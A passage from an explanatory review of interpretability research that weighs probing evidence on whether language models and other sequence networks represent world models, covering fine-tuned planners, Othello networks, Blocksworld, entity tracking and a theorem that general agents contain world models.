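Fine-tuning seems to double the amount of dynamics-preserving information when all the predicates are included, but the increase disappears when the agent's location is left out. This supports the authors' case, and they make the same point in their breakdown by predicate, where they note that the probes can't accurately recover facts found only on the more general lists.

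The random-move experiment is harder to interpret because the paper gives only averages for it. The dynamics-preserving average covers five predicates and fell by 3.2 points, so their rates fell by 16 points in total. If the rate for the agent's location fell by more than 16 points, the rates for the other four must have risen slightly overall.

### The objects the agent is holding

The currently held objects are on the value-preserving list but don't fit the pattern. On Gripper, their recovery rate was about 30 in every model, fine-tuned or not, and it fell slightly after fine-tuning in Llama 2 13B and Mistral. Pythia-70m, from which the probes couldn't recover the next object at all, scored 28.7. On Cook, the rates for the larger models were between 35 and 42, again with little difference before and after fine-tuning.

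Li, Cao and Cheung nevertheless count the objects the agent holds among the facts they recovered successfully, and use them to explain why the fine-tuned models' actions are almost always legal. Their numbers don't support this. The recovery rate hardly varies between such different models, so it may reflect the data more than the models. The baseline for recovery rates is proportional guessing, which a probe can beat by always giving the most common answer. Suppose the agent holds nothing in half the problems and a different set of objects in each of the others. Proportional guessing would be right about 25% of the time, and always answering "nothing" would be right 50% of the time. That would give a recovery rate of 33.

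The fine-tuned models must get this information from somewhere, because 95% or more of their Gripper actions were legal. The simplest explanation is that they attend to the earlier text, where each "grab" names its object. If so, a fact can matter to the goal and still be mostly missing from the last token, so failing to recover it there is weaker evidence that the goal doesn't require it.

The subgoals are also a problem for the claim that the models keep value-preserving information. Their recovery rate on Gripper was below 60 in every fine-tuned model. The paper gives a single score for the whole sequence, so the probes might have been quite reliable on the first container to visit and poor on the later ones. There is strong evidence that the last token contains what is needed for the next action, but much weaker evidence that it contains enough to work out the value of every action.

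### Only the later layers

Li, Cao and Cheung probed layers 29, 35 and 40 of the 40-layer Llama 2 13B, but none of the first 28. They used layer 35 for the main results.

Layers so close to the output are a good place to find goal-oriented information. If a model is about to write "grab the letter", we would expect a probe to find the letter there. This makes the scores for the next object less surprising, but it can't explain the high scores for the agent's location, which the model isn't about to write. An earlier layer might also contain more of the layout, though *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* gives some reason to doubt it, since its probes of every layer in an untuned CodeLlama-13B failed to recover the full layout from the last token.

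The choice of layer is a bigger problem for the six-layer transformer that the researchers trained from scratch. Its sixth-from-last layer is its first, and they don't say whether they probed a different one. They also don't report how often this transformer solved the task. Its recovery rate of 3.5 for the next object could mean that pre-training is essential, that the transformer never learned to plan, or that they probed the wrong layer.

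### Does the model use what the probes read?

Li, Cao and Cheung acknowledge that they can't be sure the models use the information the probes recovered. Unlike the researchers who studied the beakers and Othello, they never edited a hidden state to see whether the plan changed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that without such evidence one can say only that a fact is decodable, because many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the hidden states, and the model may not use any of them.

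Probes can recover information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the hidden states at the objects, but replacing those states no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. So information about the layout at the last token could still affect the plan, even if probes recover the layout at a low rate.

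In the study's results, probe scores are a poor guide to how well a model plans. On Cook, the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B solved 64.86% of the problems and the 13B version solved 85.11%, but the smaller model had a slightly higher recovery rate for the next object (77.5 compared with 74.5).

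## What does the finding imply for claims that language models have world models?

Li, Cao and Cheung think researchers may have read too much into the Othello result. Predicting legal moves requires knowing each disc's position and colour, so the board may be decodable simply because the task requires it.

Their stronger claim, that one can infer most of the board from the set of legal moves, seems to go too far. Players can move on 60 squares, so there are at most 2⁶⁰ (about 10¹⁸) sets of legal moves. If each of those squares can be black, white or empty, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ arrangements. Play can't reach all of them, but many boards share the same legal moves. Since linear probes identify the state of more than 99% of the squares correctly, the hidden states almost certainly contain more than a list of legal moves. The weaker explanation could still be right, because the model also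 has to work out legal moves on every later turn, when other discs will matter.

### Does the network learn new things in terms of the board?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested Othello networks without reading their hidden states. They define a "world model" as a rule that assigns each input to a state, which in Othello means assigning each list of moves to a board. Under this definition, a world model needn't predict the next state. They reason that a network that organises games by board should also generalise by board when it learns something new.

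They call their method an inductive bias probe. They give every board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the network on 100 labelled games, and record its predictions for other games. They do this with 100 different sets of labels and then compare pairs of games:

- **Respecting state:** how often the predictions agree when two games have reached the same board.
- **Distinguishing state:** 1 minus how often the predictions agree when two games have reached different boards.

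Both scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that always predicts 0 would respect state perfectly but distinguish nothing. A network could also score well just by checking whether two games contain the same moves in a different order. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that all contain the same moves and lead to the same board, and compared them at different points in the openings.

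The table compares networks trained on Othello moves with networks that started the labelling task from random weights. All the networks except the transformer carry a running summary of the sequence forward instead of using attention.

| Network | Respecting state, random weights | Respecting state, Othello training | Distinguishing state, random weights | Distinguishing state, Othello training |
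|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.228 | 0.632 | 0.990 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468 | 0.653 | 0.896 | 0.694 |

The trained transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. But training did not make it more consistent in how it treated identical boards, and it became worse at distinguishing different ones.

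Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. The transformer's score for distinguishing two different boards was 0.458 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.625 when they didn't. The other four networks showed the same pattern. The researchers also fine-tuned Mamba networks to output the whole board, and even when the predicted board was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. We would expect these results if the networks keep only as much of the board as their task requires.

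But the split in the scores is weaker evidence than it looks. Boards with the same legal moves probably resemble each other in other ways, so networks with random weights might show the same split, but the paper doesn't give their scores for it. The transformer's score for pairs with different legal moves (0.625) is almost identical to its score for all pairs (0.624), so pairs with the same legal moves must be rare, and they explain almost none of the network's overall failure to tell boards apart.

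Training on Othello also helped the transformer with more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% when it started from random weights. So the network had learned something useful about the board, even though it didn't reliably generalise by board when fine-tuned on 100 random labels.

Their experiment with orbits gives a clearer example of a network that predicts well without learning the underlying rule. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its answers. Instead of Newton's law, they got a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems.

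### Is fine-tuning the cause?

Li, Cao and Cheung found that the last token's representation was goal-oriented in models they had fine-tuned. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* suggests that this is not because fine-tuning removes the rest of the world. The study tested an untuned CodeLlama-13B on the boxes task, with prompts ending in words such as "Box 1 contains the", and trained linear probes on the last token's hidden state.

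One set of probes predicted whether a given object was in the box queried in the sentence, with accuracy close to 0.9 (chance was 0.5). Another set predicted which of the seven boxes held the object, if any, and its accuracy stayed below 0.3 (chance was about 0.12). On the scale used for recovery rates in the 2024 study, these scores would be about 80 for the queried box and at most 20 for the full layout.

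When the sentence names a box, the model uses attention to bring information about the relevant objects from the earlier text to the last token. It doesn't seem to keep a running account of what each box contains. The researchers supported this explanation for "put" operations by replacing the outputs of individual attention heads (the units that carry out attention) and measuring the effect on the answer.

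The way the model handles removals is even less like a world model. If the text says to remove the jar from Box 2, the model marks the jar as something not to mention at all, rather than as absent from Box 2. The researchers used this to predict new kinds of mistakes, which they then found in the model's answers.

Ordinary pre-training can therefore produce a last-token representation that contains only what is needed to predict the next word. In RePlace, fine-tuning probably taught the models which facts to gather.

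### Planners that seem to tell a different story

Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) are more optimistic in *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) on plans for Blocksworld, in which an arm stacks blocks, and Logistics, in which an airplane delivers packages. They conclude that the models partly recover a world model, and that training on random walks improves it. Li, Cao and Cheung saw no such gain when they trained on plans with random moves.

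Emami and colleagues compared three kinds of training data: optimal plans from a conventional planning program, random walks (sequences of random valid actions), and random walks that never return to an earlier state. They used the same number of plans of each kind, and the models solved nearly all of the 166 test problems in each domain.

To probe a model, the researchers stopped one of its plans at a random step and added each possible next action in turn, valid or invalid. They then applied linear probes to the model's hidden state, averaged over the words of that action. They also checked whether the model gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one.

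| Training data | F1 for whether an action is valid | All valid actions ranked first, Blocksworld | All valid actions ranked first, Logistics | Goals reached with 6 blocks (trained on 3–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | about 1.0 | 80% | 82% | 0% |
| Random walks without repeated states | about 1.0 | 36% | 33% | 53% |
| Optimal plans | about 1.0 | 9% | 4% | 59% |

Training on random walks improved the models' ranking of actions but not their hidden states, where probes for valid actions did equally well with all three kinds of data. The ranking is a questionable test of a world model, because a good planner should give a valid but pointless action a low probability, while a model that imitates random walks should give every valid action a fairly high one. Emami and colleagues mention this explanation. They also suggest that random walks cover more of the possible states, but this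 doesn't fit the table well, because they designed the walks without repeated states to cover more and those did much worse. The models trained on ordinary random walks also failed completely with a sixth block.

The two studies also used different training data. Emami and colleagues set the goal of each random walk to wherever it ended, so every plan reached its goal. In the 2024 study, the added moves didn't lead towards the goal.

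The studies' findings about hidden states agree more than their conclusions suggest. The value-preserving abstraction includes which actions are valid, so we would expect a goal-oriented representation to include this too. The layout was harder to recover. The probes did worst on which block was on which in Blocksworld and on where the packages were in Logistics. They were perfect on whether the arm was empty, but this takes no tracking, because they predicted the state after the added action, and the arm is always full after a valid "pick-up" and empty after a valid "put-down". Part of the difference may also come from the F1 score, which tends to be lower for facts that are rarely true, such as one particular block being on another.

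The choice of tokens to probe probably explains how the models can tell whether an action is valid even if they don't represent the layout. Taking block A off block B is valid only if A is on B. The added action names A and B, so the model can look up that pair in the earlier text, but checking the action doesn't require looking up C and D at the same point. CodeLlama's last token similarly encodes the contents of the box that the sentence has just named.

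Emami and colleagues report probes for individual facts only in models trained on random walks, so we can't tell whether other training data would have made the layout easier or harder to recover. They also don't report probes of Gemma before fine-tuning, or show that the model uses the information the probes recover.

### A proof that capable agents contain world models

The most direct theoretical challenge comes from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), which proves that if an agent can achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, one can work out how its environment behaves from its choice of actions alone. The paper uses "world model" in the strict sense of an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities.

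Their proof makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change. The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state and doesn't choose at random. Goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every one of these goals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of a transition, the error of the estimate is then at most

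√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action has a 50% chance of leading to a certain state. If the agent handles goals of up to 51 steps with δ = 0.1, the error is at most √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105, so the estimated probability must be between roughly 0.39 and 0.61. With goals of up to 501 steps, the maximum error falls to about 0.033.

The proof uses a series of bets. For example, a robot on a slippery floor might succeed in stepping forward 70% of the time. We give it a goal that it can achieve either by turning left and then succeeding in at most 20 of its next 50 attempts at the step, or by turning right and then succeeding in more than 20. A competent robot turns right, because more than 20 successes is much more likely. We raise the threshold until the robot starts turning left, which should happen at around 35 successes, giving an estimate of 35/50, or 0.7. We need to see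 only the robot's first action each time, not its internal workings.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to agents that can't see the whole state. It also shows that much simpler sets of goals are enough. But the extension requires goals to be about the true state of the world. If they are only about what the agent observes, an agent that sees nothing can be optimal without knowing how its world works.

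This is compatible with a hidden state that contains only what one goal requires. The bets involve many different goals, and the agent's knowledge may affect its actions only when a goal requires it. Li, Cao and Cheung probed one hidden state at a time, with the goal fixed. The same model could retrieve the crown's location if the target changed.

Richens and colleagues recover the rules of the world, such as what happens when an agent grabs an object within reach, while the probes looked for the current arrangement of objects. The theorem takes that arrangement as given because the agent can see it. A model's weights could encode the rules perfectly without its latest hidden state containing a copy of the arrangement.

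The theorem may not apply to the fine-tuned RePlace models at all. They learned one kind of goal, a target arrangement, and the proof needs goals that offer a choice like the robot's. The models also fail some problems outright, which makes δ equal to 1 for those problems, so the bound guarantees nothing for them. These failures may matter less in practice, because in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals. They also proved that one can't recover any transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is only good at goals it must achieve in its next step. The wider the range of goals a model can achieve, the stronger the case that it contains a world model, but the theorem doesn't establish that the model uses it to plan.

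### Looking things up again

Two studies from 2026 help explain how a model can pursue a goal without continuing to represent the whole situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square. They didn't fine-tune the model. Two-layer probes could identify 75% of the squares from its hidden states before it reasoned but only 60% afterwards, while the accuracy of probes for the next action rose from 41.5% to 66.5%.

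So the same shift towards the next action can happen within a single answer. It doesn't mean the model lost access to the map, which was still in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues also couldn't establish that the model used the information they decoded. When they replaced the probed hidden states in one layer at a time, the model's actions didn't change. The actions changed only when they replaced the states in all layers at once, either at the map's tokens or at the token just before the answer.

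Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence about whether models use what they represent in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They asked Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to write programs that carried out a list of subtasks, such as checking for palindromes, to test whether the model carries its current subtask forward from token to token or keeps rereading the list. Partway through a program, they replaced what selected attention heads read at the list with what those heads would have read in a prompt with a different next subtask. The rest of the model still read the original list. The model switched to the other subtask about 94% of the time, even when the two prompts used different programming languages.

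This result comes from code rather than a map of objects, and it doesn't prove that the RePlace models work the same way. But it makes rereading a realistic alternative to storing everything in the last token. An obvious experiment for RePlace would be to change what the model reads at the word "crown" and see whether the model goes to a different container.

### What a claim about world models should specify

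Anyone who claims that a language model "has a world model" should specify which state they mean, such as the full arrangement of objects or only the objects within reach. They should also specify whether the model merely encodes the current state or can also predict the next one. The Othello and RePlace probes tested only whether the model encodes the current state.

A claim that a language model has a world model also needs to specify the token and layer, since probes in RePlace could recover the layout at the words for the objects but could barely do so at the last token. It needs to specify the task too, because the painting experiment suggests that a failed probe on one task is weak evidence about what a model would represent on another.

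Finally, a claim that a language model has a world model should say whether the model uses the information it encodes. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by Lepori and colleagues that a model may build a representation from its prompt but be unable to access it for later predictions. A well-specified claim from the 2024 study would be that the fine-tuned Llama 2 13B encodes the agent's location in its last token at layer 35 when it plans in RePlace. This claim would leave open whether the model uses that information.
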